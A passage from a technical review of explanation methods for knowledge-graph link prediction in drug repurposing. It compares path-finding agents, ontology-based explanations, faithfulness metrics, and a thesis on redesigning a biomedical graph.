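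Most networks used in practice average over neighbours, as R-GCN does. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) proves that these can lack an equivalent list of rules even without negative weights. For example, a network can give a node a label if at least half of its neighbours have that label, and first-order logic can't express "at least half". If a rule has to stay valid as the graph grows, its condition can mention only the node's own types and the kinds of links it has. The condition "D targets something" is allowed, but "D targets a kinase gene" is too specific, because a thousand other targets would dilute the kinase gene's contribution to almost nothing.

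Morris and Horrocks can still derive a rule in a richer logic for any single prediction. Their restricted networks did about as well as ordinary ones or better on standard benchmarks, but some of the rules the networks had learned were nonsensical.

### Agents that walk to an answer

A path-finding agent starts at the drug and repeatedly chooses a link to follow until it stops. The node where it stops is its answer, and the path it took is the reason for that answer. MINERVA, an early agent, receives a reward only for stopping at the right answer. PoLo adds a reward for paths that fit given rules.

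Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, present REx, which also rewards informative paths:

reward = fidelity × relevance

Fidelity is 1 if the path ends at the right disease and 0 otherwise. The word has a narrower meaning here than faithfulness, since any path that arrives scores 1. Relevance measures how specific the nodes on the path are. In its simplest form, a node's information content is

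IC = −log(number of the node's links / number of triples in the graph)

A link's value is the average of its two nodes' values, and a path's relevance is the average of its links' values. Suppose a graph has 10,000 triples, D has 10 links, and G and S have 100 each. With natural logarithms, their values are 6.9, 4.6 and 4.6, so the path D–G–S has a relevance of 5.2. If the path goes through a broad drug class with 1,000 links and a value of 2.3 instead of G, its relevance is 4.0. Both paths receive a positive reward, but the agent learns to prefer the one through G. A path that ends at another disease receives no reward.

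Whether this reward favors biologically meaningful paths depends on the knowledge model. For example, an n-ary node for a single treatment may have only four links, which gives it a value of 7.8. The path from D through that node to S would score 6.8, more than the path through the gene, although the node has no biological content. REx's best version groups similar entities and counts links separately for each relation, which may reduce the problem.

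REx ends a walk as soon as it reaches the right disease, which keeps paths short. Without early stopping, its MRR on Hetionet fell from 0.427 to 0.407. The stopping rule depends on the right answer, which the agent doesn't receive. If the rule also applies during testing, it raises the score somewhat, because the agent can walk past a wrong disease but not past the right one.

The researchers tested REx on three biomedical graphs: Hetionet, PrimeKG (nearly 130,000 entities) and OREGANO (over 98,000). The table shows the MRR for predicting which diseases a drug treats. They ran the agents themselves and took the other Hetionet results from the 2021 paper on PoLo.

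| Method | Hetionet | PrimeKG | OREGANO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.205 | – | – |
| ComplEx | 0.250 | – | – |
| DistMult | 0.287 | – | – |
| AnyBURL | 0.322 | – | – |
| MINERVA | 0.370 | 0.359 | 0.220 |
| PoLo | 0.402 | 0.344 | 0.259 |
| REx | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.278 |

On drug data, models with readable reasons beat the embedding models. The result was the reverse on FB15k-237, where MINERVA had the lowest MRR (0.17) of the 12 models that Méroué and colleagues compared. One explanation is that treatments follow a few recurring patterns, such as a shared gene, which rules and paths capture well. Another is that the embedding results are from 2021 and might improve with better tuning.

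REx's lead over PoLo is small. On Hetionet it is 0.025, and the standard deviation across five training runs was between 0.004 and 0.028. If the test set was the 151 treatments from the PoLo study, REx ranked the correct answer first for about four more of them than PoLo did. Rewarding relevance raised the MRR on Hetionet and OREGANO but made no difference on PrimeKG.

To explain a prediction, REx collects the paths that reach the disease, groups them by their sequence of types and relations, and keeps the path with the highest information content in each group. It merges these paths and adds the closest class that neighbouring entities share in two ontologies, one for cancer and one for chemicals. In one example, vincristine treats lymphatic system cancer, and both that cancer and blood cancer are associated with the gene *TIA1*. From the chemical ontology, REx adds that vincristine and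 another drug in the explanation, vinblastine, are both vinca alkaloids.

Two life-science graduates rated ten REx explanations for Hetionet from 1 to 5, each alongside one from MINERVA, and REx scored higher in all ten cases. The sample is small, and the ratings measure only plausibility. Eight of REx's path types matched types that Himmelstein and colleagues had found predictive. But in Hetionet, REx relied mostly on side effects, as in "D causes a side effect that E also causes, and E treats S". Such a pattern may predict well without describing a mechanism.

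The path also leaves much of the model unexplained. It shows which links the agent followed, but not why the neural network chose them over others. The explanation is also selective. If 3 of 100 walks from D end at S, REx builds its explanation for S from only those three. Within each group, it picks the most informative path rather than the one the agent was most likely to take.

### Paths for an answer that is already fixed

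An earlier method by Nunes and Pesquita, in *Drug Repurposing Hypothesis Validation with Knowledge-infused Explanations*, explains predictions made by other systems. It finds the 5 to 10 shortest paths between the predicted drug and disease and ranks them by length and information content. For mitomycin and stomach cancer, one path is that the drug reduces the activity of the gene *TNFSF9*, which is associated with the cancer. The method would return the same path whether the prediction came from TransE, a graph neural network or a random guess.

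The same is true of a more elaborate search from 2026. Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi (2026), in *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs*, present TESSERA, which also takes a drug–disease pair as input. It works as follows:

1. From the current node, the program lists the neighbours best connected to the disease.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, ranks these neighbours, and the search follows the more promising ones more often.
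3. A language model compares the unfinished path with rival paths and gives it a value between −1 and 1.
4. The program passes this value back to the earlier choices on the path, as game-playing programs do with the value of a position.
5. Paths that reach the disease join the explanation.

The language model can only choose among links in the graph, so it can't invent one. It needs text to read, and the program gives it each node's type, label and description, but an unnamed n-ary node would have little such text.

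Jakhar and colleagues tested TESSERA on 15 drug–disease pairs, using a graph they had built by merging experts' descriptions of drug mechanisms. TESSERA recovered 83% of the nodes in the experts' descriptions, and 71% of the nodes it returned were in them. For complete paths from drug to disease, these figures fell to 33% and 27%. Some of the differences were defensible. For example, the experts' path for the blood-pressure drug benazepril went through sodium and water retention, while TESSERA's went through the hormone aldosterone.

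On a larger graph without expert paths, the three language models that had guided the search at step 3 also graded the results. When two different models guided the search for the same pair, in 49% of cases the two explanations shared less than half of their links but scored within half a point of each other. Several mechanisms can thus look equally good for one pair, so such an explanation is a poor guide to what any particular predictor used.

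TESSERA therefore explains how drug D could act on disease S, not why a model ranked S first. That may be exactly what a pharmacologist wants. But all 15 pairs were treatments with a documented mechanism, so the test does not show whether the search would build an equally convincing path for a drug that doesn't work.

### One vector for each shared meaning

*Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Sousa, Silva and Pesquita, 2023) introduces SEEK, which keeps the vectors but gives each one a meaning. SEEK predicts whether two proteins interact, or whether a gene and a disease are related, from the ontology classes that describe both members of the pair.

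An embedding method first learns a vector for each class in the ontology. For a pair of proteins, SEEK then finds the most specific classes they share, such as *calcium ion binding* and *cellular anatomical entity*. It averages the vectors of these classes, and a classifier uses the average to predict whether the proteins interact.

Suppose the two vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the classifier predicts an interaction if the first number is above 1. The average is (2, 1), so it predicts an interaction. Without *calcium ion binding*, the input is (0, 2) and the classifier no longer predicts an interaction, so this aspect is necessary. On its own, the aspect gives (4, 0) and the classifier still predicts an interaction, so it is also sufficient. Each test requires only another run of the classifier, whereas Kelpie has to relearn a vector.

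The baseline was the usual approach, which multiplies the vectors of the two entities position by position. The table shows F1 scores for XGBoost, one of the three classifiers. RDF2Vec and OWL2Vec* learn vectors from random walks.

| Vectors from | Proteins, usual | Proteins, SEEK | Genes and diseases, usual | Genes and diseases, SEEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDF2Vec | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
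| OWL2Vec* | 0.888 | 0.929 | 0.688 | 0.728 |
| TransE | 0.638 | 0.913 | 0.524 | 0.721 |

Readable parts therefore cause little or no loss of accuracy on these tasks. The results can't be compared with the MRRs above, because SEEK classifies given pairs and doesn't rank all possible answers.

However, the classifier remains opaque, and Sousa and colleagues themselves class their explanations as post-hoc. Overlap is also a problem here. Protein pairs shared about nine aspects on average, of which five or six were each sufficient alone and fewer than one was necessary. Most predictions therefore had no necessary aspect, and the reader gets a list of interchangeable reasons.

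SEEK depends on the ontology more than any other design here does. Both entities need descriptions in the same ontology, which is common for two proteins but not for a drug and a disease. The descriptions also have to be detailed. SEEK missed a likely link between two lung proteins because the ontology described both poorly and they shared only very general classes.

When a graph's entities come from different ontologies, someone has to connect the ontologies first. *ECKO* (Silva, Faria and colleagues, 2025) does this for a cancer graph meant to support path explanations. Software matched 33 ontologies and produced 193,503 equivalences between their classes. An expert manually checked the 185 equivalences that involve the project's own ontology. A wrong equivalence among the rest could place two unrelated entities under a common class, and a method like REx would then include that class in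 its explanation.

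## How can one tell whether an explanation is right?

An explanation of why a model ranks disease S first for drug D can be right in two senses. It is faithful if the model relied on the facts in the explanation, and it is useful if it helps a person judge the prediction. Researchers test faithfulness by changing those facts and observing the effect on the prediction. To test usefulness, they need people or a substitute for them.

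### Removing an explanation and retraining

The standard test of faithfulness for an embedding model is the removal test, which deletes the explanation's triples and retrains the model. Researchers usually run it once for many predictions, because retraining separately for each would take too long. Lonardi and colleagues, for instance, deleted the explanations of 50 predictions at once. If two of those predictions depend on the same facts, each may weaken partly because the other's explanation was deleted.

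The test can understate or overstate a triple's importance. When other triples carry the same information, as with the three about Penarth, a prediction can stay the same after the removal of a triple that the original model did rely on. When D has five triples and a method deletes four, S may fall because the retrained model has almost no data about D, and deleting any four might have had the same effect. A random control guards against this second error. *GRainsaCK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) presents a software library for comparing explanation methods that includes such a control. It picks random triples that contain the prediction's head, relation or tail, and a method that does no better than these picks has explained little.

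KGExplainer, Ma and colleagues' method, tests whether an explanation is sufficient by retraining only the vectors near the prediction and keeping the others fixed. Lonardi and colleagues object that the fixed vectors still reflect the whole graph, so an explanation can seem sufficient because of facts it doesn't contain.

### Length against effect

Deleting more triples usually does more damage, which gives long explanations an advantage in the removal test. Lonardi and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a set of training triples X that is good in two respects at once:

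- |X|, the number of triples, should be as small as possible.
- Ψ(X), the effect on the prediction, should be as large as possible.

For a necessary explanation, Ψ is the number of places the answer falls in rank. If removing one triple lowers a first-place answer by 15 places and removing two others lowers it by 30, neither explanation is better, because the first is shorter and the second has a larger effect. A third explanation that removes two triples and lowers the answer by 10 places would be worse than the first, which is both shorter and more effective. The explanations that no other explanation beats in this way form the Pareto front, and methods can be compared fairly by checking which of them find explanations on it.

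The definition allows an explanation to use any training triple, so we can also use it to see what a method loses by restricting its search. In one of Lonardi and colleagues' illustrations, an explanation needs three triples if the search covers only those that touch the prediction, but two if it reaches one link further.

They then ran the removal test for four methods on 50 randomly chosen first-place predictions by ComplEx for FB15k-237. They ran Kelpie twice, once with up to four triples per explanation and once with a single triple.

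| Method | Average number of triples | Average fall in rank | MRR after retraining | Predictions still first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 36 of 50 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 40 of 50 |
| Kelpie, one triple | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 39 of 50 |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 43 of 50 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 48 of 50 |

Kelpie and Data Poisoning are on the Pareto front. Kelpie's full version has the largest effect, but it deletes almost four times as many triples as the single-triple methods. Among those methods, Data Poisoning has the largest average fall, while the single-triple version of Kelpie has a lower MRR and displaces one more prediction. A difference of one prediction in 50 is too small to show which is better.

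Similar averages can also come from very different results. The AnyBURL explainer and CRIAGE have nearly the same average fall. But the figures in the table imply that the AnyBURL explainer moved six predictions to second place and one to third, while CRIAGE moved one to second and one to seventh, with the last producing most of its average.

MRR has the opposite weakness, because it gives the most weight to changes near the top of the list. Lonardi and colleagues give the example of two predictions that both rank second, for an MRR of 0.5. One method moves them to ranks 3 and 3, which gives an MRR of 0.33. Another moves them to ranks 2 and 4, which gives 0.38. Both methods lower the predictions by two places in total, but the first looks better by MRR. Lonardi and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together with the length of the explanations, and starting from predictions that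 all have the same rank.

The low overall effect is harder to interpret. Many of the 50 predictions kept their rank under every method. Kelpie also displaced fewer predictions here than in Rossi and colleagues' own test, perhaps partly because the two teams trained ComplEx differently. Lonardi and colleagues chose new settings because the model's loss on held-out data rose during training with Kelpie's settings. Their version had a test MRR of 0.311, against 0.365 with the original settings.

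Lonardi and colleagues also apply their definition to missing facts, like those IMAGINE adds to the graph. They propose drawing these facts from a model that estimates which missing triples are likely. For (France, located in, Europe), these facts could be that France borders Germany and Italy.

### Fidelity scores for graph neural networks

For a graph neural network, two scores summarise what happens when someone deletes links and reruns the trained network. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define them through the probability P that the network gives to an answer:

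Fid+ = average of [ P(whole graph) − P(graph without the explanation) ]

Fid− = average of [ P(whole graph) − P(explanation alone) ]

A good explanation is necessary, so removing it weakens the prediction and Fid+ is high. It is also sufficient, so it preserves the prediction on its own and Fid− is low. The table shows both measures for the one-layer R-GCN of the running example, which gives (D, treats, S) a probability of 0.88.

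| Explanation | P without it | P with it alone | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (E, treats, S) | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| (D, targets, G) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| (D, targets, G), (G, associated with, S) | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| All three triples | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

An explanation that includes the whole graph gets the best fidelity scores, although it explains nothing. Zheng and colleagues note that fidelity doesn't account for the size of an explanation and that their own improved scores don't solve this. Researchers can compare methods only at the same explanation size, or at several sizes, as Kubo and colleagues did.

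The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also gives a version that uses accuracy instead of probability, and describes the probability version as more sensitive. In the example, the probability stays above 0.5 in every row, so the network's yes-or-no answer never changes and the accuracy version gives every explanation a score of 0.

Other scores combine or replace the two. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which is high only if both parts are good. It also uses a measure of unfaithfulness:

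U = 1 − exp( −KL(P whole graph ‖ P explanation) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the network gives the same probabilities in both cases and grows the more they differ. In the example, U is 0.001 for the chain through G and 0.035 for (D, targets, G) alone.

Explanation methods can rank differently depending on whether their node features or their links are scored. In a link classification task in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), GNNExplainer's pertinence score was 0.76 on node features and 0.54 on links, while Deconvolution, a gradient-based method, scored 0.56 on node features and 0.81 on links. The standard deviations were 0.21 to 0.26, so a user can't infer much about a single explanation from either ranking.

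A high fidelity score can also apply to something other than the explanation the user sees. Some methods group parts of a graph into learned concepts, find rules that link the concepts to the network's answers, and then show the user a subgraph for each concept. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LogicXGNN* that researchers often measure fidelity on the concepts without checking whether the subgraphs represent them properly. The rules may then match the network even if the subgraphs shown to the user do not.

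### When deleted links make the graph unrealistic

A trained network is reliable only on inputs similar to those it learned from. Deleting links can produce a graph unlike any of them, and the prediction may then change because the graph is unfamiliar rather than because the deleted links mattered. Zheng and colleagues give the example of molecules that cause mutations, for which the usual explanation is a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, joined by two links. To compute Fid−, the researcher gives the network only those two links, although every molecule in training was much larger. In the running example, deleting (D, targets, G) leaves a drug with no links, and the network may never have seen one.

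*GInX-Eval* (2023) adds that the risk is greater for graphs than for other data because a link is either there or not. Removal can also favour certain features. If removal means setting a feature to 0, one that was already close to 0 hardly changes, however much the network depends on it.

One correction is to keep training the network on the reduced graphs, as GInX-Eval does. The network then learns to handle missing links, but it is no longer exactly the network being explained. Kubo and colleagues used a second network only to guide the search and ran the final test on the original one. They accept that the inputs in this test are unfamiliar to the network, but argue that the comparison is fair because every method faces the same conditions. It is fair only if the unfamiliar inputs affect all explanations equally, and they may not, because a connected subgraph may look more like the training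 graph than scattered links do.

Zheng and colleagues leave the network unchanged and delete fewer links. For the corrected Fid+, they delete each link of the explanation with a probability of 10%. For the corrected Fid−, they keep the whole explanation and 90% of the other links. They average the results over 50 random repetitions. For an explanation with two links, the corrected Fid+ leaves the graph intact in 81% of cases, removes one link in 18% and removes both in 1%. The scores become smaller, but the graphs stay close to those the network was trained on.

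To test the correction, they used graphs in which a known pattern determines the right label. They damaged the correct explanation step by step, removing some of its links and adding unrelated ones, and checked whether fidelity fell as the damage grew. The table shows the correlation between Fid+ and the damage for two types of graph neural network, GCN and GIN. The ideal correlation is −1.

| Data | Network | Original Fid+ | Corrected Fid+ |
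|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | GCN | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| Tree-Grid | GCN | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| Molecules | GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles | GIN | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | GIN | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| Molecules | GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The original score had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases, while the corrected score had the wrong sign in only one. These networks classified nodes and whole graphs, so the results don't show how well the correction works for link prediction on a knowledge graph.

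In the remaining case, GIN on Tree-Grid, the scores rose as the explanation got worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network didn't learn the task well. If so, it may have relied on something other than the planted pattern, and the explanation treated as correct may be wrong.

### Graphs with known answers

Planted patterns make evaluation simple, because a program can compare an explanation with the known answer. For knowledge graphs, the answers usually come from rules. GRainsaCK includes two artificial graphs, FRUNI about university students and FTREE about family trees. People wrote the rules that generate their facts, so the correct explanation of a fact is the set of triples that satisfied the rule. GRainsaCK also includes FR200K, the dataset about French royalty with explanations scored by people, which has 2,125 entities and 12,357 triples. *LinkLogic* (2024) builds a benchmark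 from family relations in Freebase. d'Amato points out that ground truth of this kind takes a lot of work to produce and doesn't exist for a new graph.

A rule explains why a fact is true, which may differ from why a model predicts it. Suppose a benchmark generates all its treatments with the rule that a drug treats a disease if it targets a gene associated with that disease. For the prediction that drug D treats disease S, the benchmark then counts the chain through gene G as the correct explanation. But the model may have placed D next to another drug, E, because they share a target, and predicted (D, treats, S) because E treats S. A method that correctly reports (E, treats, S) would fail the benchmark, while one that always returns the rule would get full marks whatever the model did.

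Zheng and colleagues formally make the same distinction between explaining a task and explaining a classifier. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input is easy to explain, even if the task is not. They prove that the two kinds of explainability occur together when the classifier makes almost no errors, provided that an explanation stays the same in any larger graph that contains it. Planted answers are therefore most useful for testing explanations of very accurate models. But where several facts each guarantee the same answer, even a perfect model may rely on only one of them.

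Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *EDGE*, trained an R-GCN to classify nodes and compared two methods that return subgraphs, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, with two that learn class expressions from the network's predictions, CELOE and EvoLearner. They measured separately how often each method's answers agreed with the true labels and how often they agreed with the network's predictions. The table gives both accuracies for molecules that may cause mutations.

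| Method | Agreement with the true labels | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| CELOE | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| EvoLearner | 0.718 | 0.694 |
| PGExplainer | 0.603 | 0.756 |
| SubgraphX | 0.579 | 0.744 |

EvoLearner learned from the network's answers but matched the true labels better than it matched those answers. It ranked first of the four methods on the true labels and third on faithfulness to the network. Its lead on the true labels is modest. The reported precision and recall imply that about two thirds of the molecules were positive, so an expression that covers every molecule would have an accuracy of about 0.66. On the other two datasets, about a research institute and rock types, the subgraph methods were more accurate on both measures.

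### Does the explanation help a person?

Removal tests can't show whether a pharmacologist learns anything from an explanation. Lonardi and colleagues suggest starting from questions that users actually ask, such as whether a model would rank a chemical reaction lower if its training data had not included the fact that one of the substances reacts with a third. A removal test can answer this question about the model. But if adding an interaction between two drugs raises the score of a treatment, only a laboratory experiment can show whether the interaction improves the outcome.

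User studies measure different things. Ratings, like those two graduates gave REx's paths, show whether an explanation seems good. The study of TxGNN, the drug-ranking network, measured whether clinicians and pharmacists judged predictions correctly, which is closer to what matters in practice. But 12 of the study's 16 predictions were correct, so a participant who accepted every prediction would have scored 75%. Explanations that only made participants more trusting could therefore raise accuracy without helping anyone spot the four errors. Using equal numbers of right and wrong predictions would remove the advantage of accepting everything.

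Experts are hard to recruit, so Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, use a language model in their place. The idea comes from a theory that a person understands a prediction if they can guess it. The language model has to complete a triple, once without the explanation and once with it:

score = (1 if it guesses the predictor's answer with the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it guesses the answer without the explanation, otherwise 0)

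Suppose the link predictor answers (D, treats, ?) with S. If the language model first guesses T, then guesses S after reading that D targets G and G is associated with S, the explanation scores 1. It scores 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it turns a right guess into a wrong one. A guess is right if it matches the predictor's answer, even if that answer is false, so an explanation can also score 1 by making a mistaken prediction understandable. Two helpful and two harmful explanations have the same average score as four neutral ones, so GRainsaCK also reports the share of each score.

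In their experiments, the scores agreed overall with users' judgements. Others can repeat this check with the datasets in GRainsaCK. However, FRUNI and FTREE treat every explanation as useful, so they can show that the language model recognises good explanations but not that it rejects bad ones. The lowest category in FR200K is for explanations that people found unintuitive, which are not necessarily misleading. In October 2025, d'Amato still listed a dedicated user study as future work.

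A language model also differs from the reader it replaces. It can already predict that Milan is in Italy without an explanation, so no explanation of that prediction can score above 0. It may also guess S only because the explanation mentions S. The score would then favour triples that name the answer, such as (E, treats, S), regardless of what the link predictor relied on.

In the LP-DIXIT evaluation, explanations with a single fact were the most effective. In Lonardi and colleagues' removal test, however, removing Kelpie's explanations of about four triples had roughly twice the effect of removing its single triples. A short explanation can thus be better for a reader even if the model relied on more facts than the explanation includes. Protocols may agree more closely in other cases. In *An Empirical Study of the Consistency between Protocols for Evaluating Explanations*, Barile, d'Amato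 and Fanizzi (2025) applied different protocols to the same methods, including CrossE, and found the results consistent overall.

### Explanations that ignore the model

d'Amato, Mahon and colleagues, in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Graphs*, raised an objection in 2023 to methods that wait for a model's output and then search a knowledge graph for a reason. They imagine two image classifiers that give the same label to a picture. One has memorised the test images, and the other has learned what the object looks like. A method that uses only the label gives both the same explanation, although they reached it in completely different ways. Such a method can't explain how a model works, because its result would be the same for any model with that output.

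Their examples are image and text classifiers, but the argument also holds for link prediction. It applies to any explanation method that always gives the same explanation for two models that both rank S first for D.

| Method | What it uses from the model | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| TESSERA, and Nunes and Pesquita's path search | The predicted drug and disease | Yes |
| AnyBURL explainer | The predicted triple | Yes |
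| Galárraga's rules | Its answers to many questions | Partly |
| Kelpie, eXpath, CRIAGE, Data Poisoning, KGEPrisma | Its vectors, and for some its training method | No |
| GNNExplainer, PaGE-Link | Its output on altered graphs | No |
| REx | The paths the agent followed | No |

Galárraga's method falls in between because it learns rules from a model's scores for many triples. Two models that agree on (D, treats, S) can therefore get different rules, but only if they differ on other triples. In the 2025 slides, d'Amato describes post-hoc methods for link prediction as independent of the embedding model. Kelpie is independent in the sense that it works with many models, but its result depends on the particular model's vectors, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

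d'Amato and colleagues conclude that a knowledge graph can help much with explanation only if it plays a part inside the model. For link prediction this condition is easier to meet than for images, because the graph is already the training data. The argument also supports a weaker requirement, that an explanation should change when the model's reasons change, and Kelpie and GNNExplainer can meet it without changing the model's design.

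Meeting that requirement doesn't make an explanation faithful. CRIAGE uses the model's vectors, but in Lonardi and colleagues' test its explanations displaced only two of the 50 predictions, while those from the AnyBURL explainer, which doesn't use the model, displaced seven. One likely reason is that embedding models often learn the same patterns as rule learners, so a good rule can identify the right triple by coincidence.

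## Does a better-designed knowledge graph give better explanations?

Few researchers have tested how redesigning a knowledge graph affects the explanations. The most direct test is a master's thesis from Leiden University, *Foundational Ontologies to Improve the Explainability of Explainable AI Algorithms*. In it, Zwart (2023) rebuilt the graph behind rd-explainer, the system that looks for drugs against the symptoms of Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Experts rated explanations from the old and new graphs, and the ratings for the two graphs did not differ significantly. However, only ten experts took part, and the two sets of explanations differed in much more than the design of the graph.

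### How Zwart redesigned the graph

A foundational ontology defines categories general enough for any subject, such as object, event and role. Zwart used the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), which separates things that persist through change, such as a person, from things that unfold over time, such as a process. It also separates types that a thing keeps for as long as it exists from types that it can lose.

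OntoUML, a diagram language based on UFO, turns these distinctions into rules for drawing a model. Zwart's example is a dog named Sesam. *Dog* is a kind because Sesam can't stop being a dog and still exist, whereas *Pet* is a role because Sesam could stop being a pet and still be the same dog. *Ownership* is a relator, which exists only to connect the dog to its owner.

The redesign had three steps. Zwart first drew a model of the medical subject from definitions and published models, without looking at the data, and researchers at Leiden University Medical Center reviewed it. A second model described the data as they were. Zwart then compared the two and settled on a compromise that left out any detail the search for drugs didn't seem to need.

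| Original graph | Redesigned graph |
|---|---|
| One type for diseases and symptoms (5,146 nodes) | 12 diseases and 5,311 phenotypes (observable traits, including symptoms) |
| Human genes (202) and related genes in other species (2,880) as separate types | One type for genes (3,163), with links to 26 species nodes |
| One type for physiological processes (50) | Biological processes (24), cell components (17) and molecular functions (9) |
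| Drug – targets – gene | Drug – targets – gene product – is product of – gene |
| Anatomical structures (20) | None |

The number of node types rose from 8 to 12, while the number of relations fell from 24 to 21. For example, the original graph had one relation for any two genes with a common ancestor and another for pairs in which neither gene had since been duplicated. Zwart merged them because genes related in either way probably have similar functions.

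UFO's distinctions also affected the types. The original graph gave *orthologs*, genes that share an ancestor with a gene in another species, their own type. Zwart classified them as genes, because an ortholog is a gene defined by its relation to another gene.

Comparing the two models also uncovered errors in the original graph. Some links recorded a genotype as a gene's phenotype, and others recorded a disease as a variant of a gene. The program that built the graph had inferred each node's type from the first letters of its identifier, whereas Zwart took the types directly from the source database, Monarch. The number of distinct combinations of head type, relation and tail type fell from 72 to 37.

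Not every change was an improvement. The gene products lengthen the path from a drug to its target gene by one link, but the graph has no facts about how these products interact. Zwart came to regard this as a design error. The species nodes also create shortcuts, since any two genes of the same species are now two links apart, even if their functions are unrelated.

### Similar accuracy, slightly more consistent predictions

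Zwart ran the rd-explainer pipeline ten times on each graph. The pipeline uses edge2vec for the starting vectors, GraphSAGE for the predictions and GNNExplainer for the explanations. Accuracy was similar on the two graphs.

This accuracy is a poor measure of how well the network predicts drug treatments. The network learns to tell linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones, whatever the relation between them. About 65% of the links in the original graph connect related genes, while only 31 of its 82,899 links are known treatments. The redesigned graph has 66 known treatments among 85,878 links. If a tenth of the links go into the test set, as in the study that introduced rd-explainer, the test set would include about three treatments from the original graph and seven from the redesigned one. The network could therefore become much better or worse at predicting treatments with almost no change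 in its overall score.

The predictions were somewhat more consistent across runs on the redesigned graph. Zwart took each run's three highest-ranked drugs for each of 27 symptoms, which gives 81 drug–symptom pairs per run. Two runs on the original graph shared 38.35% of their pairs on average, or about 31 of 81. On the redesigned graph they shared 42.36%, or about 34. Four pairs appeared in all ten runs on the original graph, and six appeared in all ten on the redesigned one.

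The design of the graph may not be why the runs agreed more often. Zwart tuned the settings for the redesigned graph but used rd-explainer's existing settings for the original. For the redesigned graph, edge2vec therefore took six random walks from each node instead of two and produced vectors of 64 numbers instead of 32, and the network learned in smaller steps. These differences could make runs more alike. The model may also have favoured a popular drug. Five of the six pairs on which all runs agreed contain levosimendan, a heart drug, and if a model recommends one drug for many symptoms, its runs will agree more often. Zwart did not check whether the more consistent predictions were also more often correct.

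### Labels that the model may not use

Zwart also gave every link in the redesigned graph the same relation and retrained the model, and accuracy stayed about the same. When Zwart instead replaced the edge2vec vectors with random ones, the model overfitted, and two runs shared only 3.68% of their pairs. The starting vectors therefore matter a great deal, but the relation labels that edge2vec is supposed to build into them seem to matter little.

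Relation labels can affect the model only through edge2vec, because neither GraphSAGE nor the scoring of drug–symptom pairs uses them. If edge2vec also makes little use of them, renaming or merging relations changes what the reader sees but can hardly change a prediction. Adding or removing nodes and links, however, does affect the model.

The test used overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the links between genes, so the labels could still matter for treatments. But even a model with a vector for each relation doesn't necessarily use the labels, as the scrambled-relation experiment showed for RotatE on the full GNBR graph.

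### Longer explanations and no better ratings

GNNExplainer often returned explanations that did not connect the drug to the symptom, and Zwart kept only those that did. The redesigned graph gave 17 usable explanations from predictions that all ten runs agreed on. The original graph gave too few from the same kind of predictions, so Zwart also included predictions made by at least six runs and obtained ten explanations.

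| Average per explanation | Original graph | Redesigned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node types | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Relation types | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Triples | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Links on the shortest path from drug to symptom | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The redesign also changed the explanations. Every explanation from the original graph started with a gene that the drug targets, whereas those from the redesigned graph started with another symptom that the drug already treats and continued through genes to the predicted symptom. Zwart suspects that the gene products pushed the targets too far from the drugs.

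Another possible cause is that the explanations are about different drugs. All ten explanations from the original graph concern neratinib, a cancer drug, as a treatment for delayed speech or for delayed development in general. All 17 from the redesigned graph concern levosimendan, as a treatment for an irregular heartbeat or for disease of the heart muscle. Each average covers only one drug and two predictions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the drug.

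For the ratings, Zwart picked one explanation at random for each of the four predictions and put each in its own questionnaire, with a short description of its main paths. Ten experts on Duchenne or on drug repurposing took part, five for each graph. They rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5:

- **Clarity:** the explanation uses concepts and relations unambiguously.
- **Parsimony:** the explanation is not too complex.
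- **Completeness:** the information is sufficient to explain a new drug candidate.
- **Soundness:** the paths are useful for finding drug candidates.

The table gives the average ratings. The intervals, calculated from the individual ratings in the thesis, show which true differences are compatible with those ratings. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two sets of explanations were equally good.

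| Aspect | Original | Redesigned | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 2.80 | 2.40 | −0.40 | −2.0 to +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Parsimony | 3.40 | 2.60 | −0.80 | −3.1 to +1.5 | 0.45 |
| Completeness | 2.60 | 2.80 | +0.20 | −1.1 to +1.5 | 0.72 |
| Soundness | 3.80 | 2.80 | −1.00 | −2.8 to +0.8 | 0.23 |

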